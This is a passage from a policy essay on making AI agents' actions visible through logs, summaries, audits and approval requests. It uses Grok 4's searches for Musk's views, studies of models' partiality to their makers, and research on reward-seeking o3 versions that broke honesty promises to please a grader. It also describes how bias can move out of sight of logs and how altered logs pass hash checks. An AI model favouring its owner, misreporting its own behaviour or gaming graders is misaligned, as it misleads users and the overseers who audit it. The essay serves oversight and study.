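Narrow disclosure rules also let people shift to conduct the rules don't cover. The short-selling rule covers derivatives, so investors can't avoid disclosure by using them to make the same bet. The toxic-release register, however, covers only listed chemicals and counts them in pounds. A factory could look cleaner by switching to an unlisted chemical or to a smaller amount of something more poisonous. When Massachusetts factories explained why they had stopped reporting a chemical, about 7% said they had replaced it with another. Some of those replacements were probably safer, but readers couldn't tell which from the pounds reported.

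In the model, h includes only what the person making the decision loses by using a substitute, so conduct can move to a form that does much more harm to everyone else. When a chief executive cancels research to meet a profit target, for example, shareholders bear most of the cost, perhaps years later, while the executive may collect a bonus this year. Making executives return their bonuses if the company's accounts were false doesn't raise their cost of canceling research, because the accounts can be accurate.

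Self-reporting makes hiding even easier if nobody checks the reports. Influencers decide whether to label their own posts. Factories often estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and EPA audits only a small number of their reports each year. US mine owners had less opportunity to hide problems, because government inspectors issue the safety citations that investors read.

Researchers could look for displacement in these cases only because they had data beyond the figures each rule focused on. They had confidential reports on short sales, company accounts showing cash flows and production costs, records of chemical use in Massachusetts, and the text of unlabeled Instagram posts. Without a second source, no one can tell from a fall in the published figure whether the conduct has stopped or moved.

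## Has exposure changed an AI system's behavior, and where could the behavior move?

No law has yet made developers show their agents' searches, so nobody can study AI companies the way Bennear studied factories. The nearest case is Grok 4, whose developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, chose to display its searches. In July 2025 users saw Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own, and xAI announced a fix within a week. The searches were easy to spot and quick to change, but it is much harder to tell whether Musk's views still shape the answers.

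### A search anyone could read

Musk unveiled Grok 4 on July 9. The next day Jeremy Howard, a data scientist following up other users' posts, published a video of the model answering his question about whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. He had told it to answer in one word. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions*, the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views" appeared on the screen. Grok went through 29 of Musk's tweets and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel".

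MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that, by Howard's count, 54 of the 64 citations referred to Musk's views. The tweets and web pages also total 64. If both counts come from the same run, at least 25 of the web pages were about Musk too.

Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he reproduced the result on his first attempt, using a paid subscription. One of Grok's searches on X, Musk's social network, began with "from:elonmusk", which limits the results to posts from Musk's account. But the behavior varied from run to run and with small changes in wording.

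| Run | What Grok looked up | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Howard: "Who do you support" | 29 of Musk's tweets and 35 web pages | Israel |
| Willison: the same question | Musk's stance and posts (10 web pages and 19 tweets) | Israel |
| Another user: the same question | Grok's own earlier statements (40 web pages) | Palestine |
| Willison: "Who should one support" | Three web searches and two searches of X | A long reply with a comparison table |

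Journalists found the same behavior on other subjects. The Decoder mentions searches for Musk's views on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports that when asked whether people should colonize Mars, Grok began with Musk's latest posts and gave his opinion as its main answer. When asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok found that Musk hadn't posted about the election, but noted that one candidate's $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". Grok didn't cite Musk in most of AFP's tests.

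Users noticed within about a day of the launch, and they needed no special skill to understand a search query with Musk's name in it. Someone who saw only the answer, "Israel", would not have known about the search. Grok's own account would have misled users too. When AFP asked whether its programming included instructions to consult Musk, Grok answered no and called such searches "not a default or mandated step". That may have been true of its instructions, but it was a poor guide to what Grok did.

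Potential customers also noticed. Willison told the Associated Press that he needed transparency if he was going to build software on the model (Willison, 2025).

### What xAI changed

On July 15 xAI published an explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduces. xAI said that when users asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions. Because it identified itself as an xAI model, it then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI also said that when users asked for Grok's surname, the model searched the web because it has none, and picked up a viral joke in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

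The company made two relevant changes to its published system prompt. It told Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also told Grok to rely on its existing knowledge for questions about its own identity, behavior or preferences, and to "avoid searching on X or web in these cases".

The instruction not to search makes the result hard to interpret. "Who do you support" is a question about Grok's preferences, so Grok should now answer it without searching. An action log with no search for Musk could mean that the model ignores his views, or that it learned them in training. xAI had a good reason for the instruction, given the MechaHitler joke, but the instruction also removed the evidence that had alerted users.

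Howard's test also became harder to repeat. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025*, an unofficial copy of the prompt, permits Grok to ignore users' format restrictions on subjective political questions. A tester who demands one word may now get three paragraphs, which are harder to compare with the original answer.

xAI did not regard the new wording as a complete cure. In November 2025 the public prompt still acknowledged Grok's tendency to cite its creators' public remarks when asked for its own opinion, according to AI News' *Grok says Elon Musk is better than basically everyone except Shohei Ohtani* (2025). The prompt added that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works". Exposure had changed xAI's instructions within days, but four months later the company was still working on the model.

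### What the searches can't prove

The searches show that Grok consulted Musk's posts, but not that the posts determined its answer. It answered "Israel" in two runs where it searched Musk's posts and "Palestine" in one where it didn't, which is suggestive but could easily be chance. A tester with enough access could reverse the opinions in the posts, much as Abbas and colleagues changed the dates in web pages, and see whether Grok's answers changed. If they stayed the same, the search would be embarrassing but wouldn't have affected the answers.

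In one run, Grok's reasoning trace included the words "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered", according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*. This is some evidence of what drove the answer, but a trace can misstate that, so it doesn't replace the experiment.

The searches also don't show that anyone at xAI wanted them. The system prompt at the time didn't mention Musk, and it included an instruction to find sources representing all sides of controversial questions. Willison guessed that Grok had connected xAI, its maker, with Musk, xAI's owner, and thought there was a good chance the behavior was unintended. xAI gave much the same explanation four days later. The explanation fits the evidence, but xAI had an obvious interest in calling the behavior an accident, and outsiders couldn't inspect Grok's training to check.

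Whether the bias was deliberate makes little difference to a user who wants an independent answer, but it matters more for predicting what xAI would do next. If the bias was a mistake, xAI would want to remove the influence, but if xAI had wanted the influence, it might only want to remove the search.

### Do the answers still follow the owner?

Even in the summer of 2025, Grok's answers could move toward Musk's opinions without a search. *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), from the radio program Here & Now, recounts that Grok told one user the greatest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation. Musk objected and promised to fix the answer by morning, and it changed to low fertility rates, one of his favorite concerns.

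The New York Times tested such changes more systematically by putting 41 political questions to Grok under different system prompts that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times's finding that by July 11 the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third. A version for businesses that ran without these prompts gave more neutral answers, so the system prompt seems to have caused much of the slant. But the July 11 result came before xAI's fix, and it measures political slant rather than agreement with Musk.

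In November 2025, Grok began praising Elon Musk. It called him the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness" and said he was smarter than Albert Einstein, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Musk blamed users for manipulating Grok with their prompts. That might explain some of the sillier answers, but xAI had already acknowledged a related tendency in its prompt for Grok.

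Later political tests had mixed results. Schaul (2026) tested six leading models for The Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than the other five models, but 40% of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. On trans rights, it argued only for the right-leaning position, which matches Musk's. The Decoder sees this as a sign of deliberate intervention, but one match is weak evidence, since a model with any right-leaning answers will agree with Musk on something. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Post's whole method was unsound.

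In a larger experiment, *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested for loyalty to the company instead of political agreement. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked 25 kinds of question, such as whether a story was accurate or whether the reader should boycott the company. Other models scored the replies from 1 to 5 for how favorable they were to the company.

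A simple average would be misleading, because Grok might be kinder to every company, or the stories about xAI might be worse. The researchers therefore estimated something close to this:

partiality = [(a company's models on its own stories − the same models on other stories) − (other companies' models on the same two sets)] ÷ 4

Dividing by 4, the distance from 1 to 5, puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose Grok averages 3.1 on stories about xAI and 2.9 on the rest, while its rivals average 2.6 and 3.0. Grok is 0.2 points more favorable on xAI stories and its rivals are 0.4 points less favorable, so partiality is (0.2 + 0.4) ÷ 4, or 0.15.

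These scores are invented, but the result is close to what Finke and Casper found for xAI.

| Company | Partiality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

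Finke and Casper put the story in the prompt, so the bias didn't depend on a visible search. They also used the models through an API, so the system prompt in xAI's own app probably wasn't responsible. One of the stories was a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts. When asked how a reader should change their behavior toward xAI, Grok 4.3 advised no change and called the incident "a transient reasoning quirk". The researchers chose that reply because it was unusually favorable.

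The researchers don't know what caused the partiality. A company could have trained for it, or caused it accidentally by training on its employees' writing. A model could also have developed a goal of protecting its maker. For each of the four companies whose models were partial, the newest model tested was the least partial. That may be progress, or newer models may be better at recognizing a test.

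Grok therefore still favors its maker without a search, at least when discussing bad news about xAI. None of these tests compared its answers with a long list of Musk's positions. A better test would use subjects on which Musk has recently changed his mind, with search turned off for both Grok and other companies' models. If only Grok's answers changed with his, that would be strong evidence that it still follows him.

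Exposure may have little effect on a bias that xAI willingly advertises. Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, reports that in March 2026 Musk promoted Grok 4.20 as "BASED", slang for unapologetically opinionated, and that X presented it as the least politically correct chatbot.

### Five places for the same influence

A developer can make an agent favor its owner's views, or shops that pay commission, without a search that includes the owner's name. Under the earlier cost model, showing searches makes one form of influence less attractive to the developer, who can still weigh the others.

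| Where the influence is | Does the action log reveal it? | What the move costs | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search | Yes, if the log includes the query | Almost nothing, but readers may notice | Read the logs of repeated runs |
| The system prompt | No, because it isn't a tool call | Minutes of editing, plus the risk of a leak | Compare answers before and after a change, or with and without the prompt |
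| Training | No | New training data, computing time and checks for side effects | Ask matched questions across companies' models |
| Ranking inside the search tool | Only partly: it shows the results but not why they came first | Little for a company that owns the search engine, more for others | Run the same query elsewhere, or set up matched test pages |
| A second agent | Only the request and the reply, unless the log covers both agents | More computing and a slower answer | Set up pages that record visits, and test the whole product |

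The system prompt is the easiest alternative to a search, and xAI's prompts have repeatedly caused trouble. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed it after people pointed it out, and its chief engineer told users he was glad the company kept its prompts open, according to Fortune (2025). In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized change and promised to publish all its system prompts, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*.

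Publication helps only if the company publishes the prompts it uses. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend politically correct people. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line wasn't in the published history. xAI was updating the public copies by hand, so the omission may have been careless rather than deliberate. xAI's GitHub page shows no change to its published prompts since November 18, 2025, although the company updated other projects there as recently as September 2026.

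Other companies publish less or publish selectively. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no such openness for the main systems of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude chat products, but they don't apply when programmers call the models directly. The institute also cites Willison's observation that the published prompts leave out descriptions of the model's tools. This omission is important for an agent because a tool's description can affect when and how the model searches.

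Outsiders can sometimes detect a change to a prompt they can't read. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a test that works in four steps:

1. Ask a model the same open questions many times, then do so again later.
2. Turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the numbers for each batch.
3. Measure how similar the two averages are.
4. Shuffle answers between the batches many times. If the real batches are less similar than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, flag a change.

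In a trial on Grok 4 with xAI's real prompt, the test flagged all 37 comparisons in which the prompt had been changed and none of the 13 in which it hadn't. But all 37 used the same rewritten prompt, which gave Grok a conservative Christian outlook. The test can also react to a typo in the prompt, and it needs answers from before the change, so it would miss a bias that was there at launch.

Changing a model's training takes longer than changing its prompt, as xAI's unfinished fix suggests, but training leaves no instruction for anyone to find. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, Business Insider saw internal documents with instructions for xAI's data labelers to mark examples of "woke ideology". A list of Grok's searches wouldn't reveal that guidance or its effects. Finke and Casper needed thousands of replies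 to measure partiality, and they say a user couldn't detect it in normal conversation. Researchers could adapt this method to shopping by asking several companies' agents to choose between similar vacuums, some from shops that pay the agent's developer and some from shops that don't.

Influence over search results is harder to classify because the agent itself may do nothing wrong. It could send a neutral query and read the top results, while the search tool ranks the owner's posts or paying shops first. xAI publishes the code that ranks posts in X's "For You" feed, but Grok's search tool may not choose results the same way. An auditor could run the same query on other search engines, but their results often differ for innocent reasons. A more controlled test would be to create two nearly identical shop pages, enroll one in the commission program, and see which one the tool returns first.

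Grading the sources that agents choose is another option. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and found that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That combined figure doesn't show how often answers failed on source selection, or whether the search tool or the model was at fault.

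The vacuum agent could also ask a second agent to find three good shops. Its own log would then show one request and one reply, but not the shops the second agent had rejected. Developers have ordinary reasons to divide work this way, so doing it isn't suspicious in itself. A rule could require logs from every agent involved, but one company may not have access to another's records. Willison had a similar difficulty with Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version of Grok 4. It seemed to reveal its system prompt, but he couldn't tell whether it had instead searched for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt and repeated that.

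Combining these tests can narrow down where a bias comes from. Suppose matched requests show that the vacuum agent favors shops that pay commission:

- If its search results already favor those shops, the auditor should examine the search tool.
- If the results are balanced, the auditor can run the agent without its system prompt. If the favoritism disappears, the prompt is probably responsible.
- If it persists, training is the more likely source, unless the product uses another agent.

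The New York Times did something like the second step when it compared Grok with and without xAI's political instructions. Most outsiders can't do this for a shopping agent, because they can't remove the developer's prompt.

### When the model learns what the grader sees

Training can also change what a model displays without its developer intending it. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated one, scores a model's attempts at many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader scores the action log, the model learns to produce logs that score well. For example, if a developer rewarded a shopping agent for opening more shops' pages, an agent that opened ten pages and ignored nine could score as well as one that compared all ten prices. Its log would be accurate but would make the search look more thorough than it was.

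It is difficult to tell whether a model is seeking a high score or trying to do what its developer intended, because both usually lead to the same behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these motives by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to be honest.

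| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The 87% was close to how often it broke the promise before reading any invented documents, so the larger change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty. This is partly encouraging, because good grading can produce good behavior, but that behavior may then depend on what the model believes about the grader.

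On 14 coding tests, o3 also increasingly favored the grader's style preferences over those of users or developers, though the trend varied between tests. Training a separate open model to cheat for a higher score raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. These were experimental versions, and safety training might have reduced the effect in products people use. The researchers warn that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them in its reasoning.

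A developer embarrassed by a visible search could therefore train the model to stop making such searches without making its answers more independent. If training penalizes searches for the owner's posts but never checks whether the answer follows the owner's opinion, the model could stop searching and still give the same answer. There is no evidence that xAI did this. But any public score based on logs could have the same effect once developers train their agents to do well on it. To reduce that risk, an auditor could also score something the log doesn't contain, such as whether the shopper could have bought the same vacuum for less at a shop the agent never recommended.

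## What should be shown, and to whom?

A shopper, an auditor and a rival developer would each want something different from the log of the vacuum search. Lawmakers or developers could choose one or more of the five options below.

| Option | What the shopper learns | What an auditor learns | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step on screen by default | All four searches and six pages, if she reads them | Little, unless users share what they saw | How the agent handles one request, which he could learn by making it himself |
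| A short summary, with the full log one click away | That the agent left one shop unchecked, and the rest if she clicks | The same as above | The same as above |
| A complete log she can export | The same as above, with a copy to keep or show someone | Patterns across users, if enough of them donate logs | The same patterns, if he can collect enough logs |
| Access for accredited auditors or researchers | Only what they publish | Whether the agent skips the third shop in most runs, and whether shops that pay do better | Only what they publish, unless the logs leak |
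| Approval requests for consequential actions | The shop and price, before she pays | What she approved, but not whether she understood it | Almost nothing |

### Every step on the screen

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of whether personal agents remember how their users like to work, describes settings that range from silence to full narration. A silent agent choosing a vacuum would give only its recommendation. A "bookend" agent would add a sentence before the work and another after it, and a fully narrating agent would add one for each of the ten tool calls. But nobody can tell from the narration alone whether the model left something out, so a developer should build the step-by-step display from the action log.

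Seeing the work live gives people a chance to redirect it. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), designers who could watch an agent working on a shared canvas wanted to step in before it finished. But a canvas is much easier to follow than a list of tool calls. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026), Jang and Sundar argue that ChatGPT's agent mode shows too many steps for users to review, which could make them less willing to oversee it at all.

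Some people who build agents see the same conflict. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built systems in which several agents share a job. One said the agents "talk a lot", which made them hard to keep track of, and wanted a way to jump to particular parts of the conversation. Another thought it was too early to show users the inner workings, but that developers needed them to find bugs. Naik and colleagues conclude that details meant for developers can overwhelm users, while summaries meant for users can leave out details needed for a compliance audit. They recorded the builders' opinions and didn't test whether users did better with less detail.

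Much of this conflict comes from trying to serve everyone with one display. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends separate views for users, auditors and other affected people, all linked to the same record. If the vacuum agent emailed the third shop, for example, the shop's staff would need to know who was responsible for the email and how to correct a mistake, but not what else the shopper had looked at.

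A full list also makes it hard to see what the agent didn't do. To notice that it skipped the third shop, the shopper would have to compare the search results with the list of opened pages.

### A summary with the log one click away

A summary for the user could read: "Checked 2 of the 3 shops found. Assumed you have no pets. The first shop pays us a commission." Each sentence would come from a different source. The program could take the first from the action log, provided it can recognize which results are shops. The second depends on the model reporting its own assumption, and the third would come from the developer's contracts. The display should make these sources clear, because the sentence about pets is the least reliable.

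Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommend an overview with easy access to the details. Wu and colleagues found that people succeeded in checking an agent's work mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. Clicking on the overview should therefore show users the pages and the text that reached the model, not a longer description of the work.

Many people won't click to see more details. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a Google-funded guide for managers, describes a survey of 400 users, developers and policymakers. Users gave citations and sources high priority, but only 32% had ever opened a model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's uses and limits. People may care more about a log of their own purchase than about a model card. Still, the shopper shouldn't have to click to find what she needs to know before she pays. The summary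 should include the commission and the unchecked shop, but the ten tool calls can go behind a click.

The main danger is that the developer chooses what to summarize. A summary such as "Compared trusted retailers" would be short and useless. A rule could require a few specific facts and leave the rest of the design to the developer.

For a small firm that runs its agent's tools itself, this should cost little. If the firm buys search from a larger company, the rule would have to require that company to pass on the list of searches and pages. Otherwise, the small firm would be responsible for records it can't get.

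### A log the user can keep

An exported log is most useful after something goes wrong. The shopper could show it to someone who repairs vacuums, or send it to her bank if the agent bought the wrong model. Stone (2026) proposes saving the log as a single file that people could email or store, and that anyone could check for later changes with free, standard software.

Exports would also help researchers, who have already learned a lot about citations from conversations that users donated. But a rival could collect exports in bulk to distill the model. The developer could limit bulk downloads and still let the shopper download her own log, though a strict limit might also block a researcher who had permission from thousands of users.

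Other people's privacy is harder to protect once a file leaves the developer's system. The export could leave out passwords and the text of a colleague's calendar. But if the user and her colleague later disagree about what the calendar said, they won't be able to check it in the redacted copy.

The bank also can't tell whether the shopper edited the file. A log kept by the developer has the same problem, since the developer could edit it after a complaint.

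### How linked hashes expose later edits

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log for AI agents that uses hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text. Changing one character produces a different code, and there is no known practical way to write a second text with the same code. The proposal is one author's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards and has not adopted it.

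The method links each record to the one before it:

1. Record 0 marks the start of the run. It contains no earlier hash.
2. When the program adds record 1, it first puts record 0 into a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same text. It calculates the hash of that text and stores it in record 1.
3. It repeats this for every new record, so record 8 contains the hash of record 7.
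4. Suppose someone later edits record 7 to hide which shop the agent visited. An auditor recalculates the hash of record 7 and finds that it no longer matches the one in record 8.
5. The editor could put the new hash in record 8, but that changes record 8, which then no longer matches the hash in record 9. He would have to rewrite every record to the end of the log.

As a formula:

hash stored in record N = SHA-256(standard form of record N − 1)

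SHA-256 is a widely used method of calculating hashes. Someone who controls the whole file could still rewrite all of it, so Sharif recommends storing a final hash of the session in a separate system. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log kept on the operator's own systems may reveal tampering but still requires people to trust the operator. The paper mentions a public alternative, Certificate Transparency, an open log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

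To protect privacy, Sharif's format stores only a hash of each query and response, so the shopper's log would show that the agent called a search tool but not what it searched for. A developer could keep the text elsewhere and link it to the log, but the draft doesn't require this. Hashing may not fully protect her privacy, because someone who suspected that she had looked up a particular disease could hash that query and compare the result with the hashes in her log.

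The format does allow deletion. If she asks the company to erase a record, the company replaces it with a marker that keeps the original's hash, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. Anyone checking the log would know that the company had deleted a record, but not what it contained.

### Who else was writing it down?

Linked hashes can't show whether a record was true or complete when the program wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with aider, a coding agent. They added linked hashes to its log, then made the program leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The hashes passed the check in all 28 runs.

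Logs can also be incomplete by accident. Another coding agent, SWE-agent, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs without any interference. Its program had rejected some of the model's replies, for example because they contained several tool calls at once, and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 systems for building and running agents, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the system itself.

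Checking a log against a second record exposes alterations more reliably than reading the log carefully. When the researchers altered logs, a panel of people identified 37% of the altered ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. One AI model identified 49% and wrongly flagged 5%. The researchers also kept a separate record of what passed between the agent's model and the program. Comparing the logs with that record exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

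The researchers could do this because they ran the agents on their own machines. An outsider can't place a recorder between ChatGPT's model and the software around it unless OpenAI agrees. It is more practical to get a second record from the websites an agent visits. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that the user, the agent and each outside service keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier. The service would record the request it received, even if the agent reported sending a different one.

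For that to work, websites have to recognize the agent. A draft from the IETF (2026) would require every agent to have a unique identifier, partly for auditing. But if the shopper's agent used the same identifier everywhere, shops could combine their records to track her. An identifier that named only the developer and product would protect her privacy better, although it couldn't link a particular visit to her purchase.

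### Access for auditors and researchers

In the best-known proposal for giving outsiders information about agents, Chan and colleagues suggest three measures. With identifiers, websites and other people would know they were dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring would let the company running the agent stop a problem as it happened, for example by pausing an unusually large purchase until the user confirmed it. Activity logs would let investigators work out afterwards what had gone wrong. The company can monitor an agent without keeping logs, which matters to customers who don't want it to store their data.

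Chan and colleagues offer these measures as options and don't settle which ones the law should require. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) goes further and argues that both developers and regulators should prioritize this kind of visibility. It adds that regulators could use the information to see whether their rules work.

To limit the loss of privacy, Chan and colleagues suggest varying how much detail each outsider sees and how many records they can reach. For the vacuum agent, there could be three levels:

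- **Totals:** how often the agent opened each shop's page, and which shops pay commission. This could reveal a pattern of favoritism, but the auditor would have to trust the developer's count.
- **Logs without names:** the searches and pages from individual runs. An auditor could see that the third shop's site was often down, which would be an innocent explanation. An unusual search could still identify someone, however.
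- **One person's full log:** available only for a stated reason, such as the shopper's complaint. This is the most useful level for a single mistake and the most intrusive.

Auditors may not need many real logs. Suppose the agent skips the third shop in 20% of runs when that shop pays commission and 30% when it doesn't. With about 300 test runs of each kind, an auditor would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test requests could come from invented shoppers, so the tests wouldn't expose anyone's private information. The auditor would still need a sample of real logs to check that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

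A developer might accept outside access more readily if auditors had to wait before publishing. A six-month delay would keep rivals from learning a new search technique during that time and let the developer fix a security hole. But the findings would come too late for someone who had used the agent to choose a vacuum, and the developer might have replaced the agent by then. A delay also wouldn't protect users' privacy, because a medical diagnosis is just as sensitive six months later.

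Common formats would make audits cheaper and let auditors compare companies. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, an international standard in its final draft, sets out common requirements for recording events in AI systems. But companies could agree on a format that omits information auditors need. If every company used Sharif's format without storing the text elsewhere, an auditor could compare how many searches their agents ran but not what the agents searched for.

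Auditors also need a precise claim to check. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, says that a company should specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and how the auditor will decide. For example, one unapproved purchase would disprove the claim "Users approved every purchase our agent made in March". To confirm it, the auditor would need a complete list of purchases from someone other than the developer, such as a payment company. Without that list, Zhao would have the auditor report that the claim was undecidable and name the missing record.

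An audit costs small developers more per user. If it costs $50,000, a developer with 10 million users pays half a cent per user, and one with 10,000 users pays $5. A law could exempt small developers, but any sharp cutoff gives companies a reason to stay just below it, as some Massachusetts factories may have done. It might be better to base the exemption on what the agent can do, since a small firm's agent that moves people's money can cause serious losses and a large company's recipe agent probably can't.

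### Asking only before consequential actions

Of the five options, only approval requests make the agent stop. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most agents work through a task by themselves and leave the user to inspect the result. Inspecting the result is enough for a recommendation, which the shopper can ignore, but it comes too late for a purchase.

Asking users to approve every action doesn't work well either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of requests. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect. For example, a command to run "setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain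 anything.

Many products let people click "always allow" to stop permission requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this the most common approach in real products and the worst for long-term security, because each click permanently expands what the agent can do without asking. Salerno and colleagues suggest that requests show whether the user can undo an action and carry stronger warnings when she can't. They also warn against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, since people may be tired or in a hurry.

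Standing rules could reduce the number of requests. For example, the shopper might let the agent spend up to $50 without asking. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that permission given in advance may not suit a later situation. The $50 rule would let the agent buy a $40 filter when the shopper needs one, but it could also let the agent order one every week.

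Even a well-timed request can leave out important information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. "Buy this vacuum from the first shop for $279?" is accurate but omits the unchecked shop and the commission. The request should repeat both facts from the summary. Her approval should cover only that vacuum, shop and price, so the agent has to ask again if the price rises to $299.

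### The case against any mandate

Opponents of a display mandate have a strong argument in how agents have changed. A law written when Claude Code could work alone for only a few seconds might have required every step to appear on the screen. Today that rule would produce thousands of lines that almost nobody would read, and companies would have to keep paying for the display even after finding something better.

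A law could instead forbid developers to let commissions influence recommendations unless they tell the user. The ban would apply wherever the influence came from, so it would address displacement better than a display rule. But a regulator would still have to prove the influence, which could require matched tests and access to the agent.

Liability would let developers choose their own safeguards and make them pay when their agents cause harm. It could work well when an agent empties a bank account, but it works badly for the shopper, who won't sue over $30 even if she discovers that the third shop sold the same vacuum for $249. If a million people lost $30 each, a regulator or a group lawsuit could recover the money, but only after someone noticed the losses.

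A log alone doesn't get her the money back either. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources about agents. They found clear descriptions of records of the agent's actions in 37 sources, ways to recover from a mistake in two, and a way to challenge an action in only one. The sources aren't a representative sample, and companies may have procedures they haven't published. Even so, if a rule gave people records but no way to complain, they would have better evidence and nowhere to submit it.

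Market choice is the lightest alternative, and it is more promising for businesses than for individuals, who can't negotiate contracts. A company that buys an agent for thousands of employees can demand logs in the contract. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that AIUC-1, a private standard, already requires logs of an agent's whole chain of actions. But buyers may not ask for logs at first. One builder interviewed by Naik and colleagues said that new customers first want proof that a system works, and that transparency becomes important once they rely on it.

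These objections are much stronger against a compulsory display than against a duty to keep records. Bans and liability both depend on evidence, and the developer often controls most of it. If a court needs proof that the agent favored a paying shop, a developer that deleted its logs could be better off than one that kept them. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't contain the answer. If a developer failed to keep a record the law required, a court could assume the record would have hurt the developer's case, so deleting it would no longer help. For this to be fair, the law would have to specify in advance which records to keep and for how long, and excuse deletions that users had requested.
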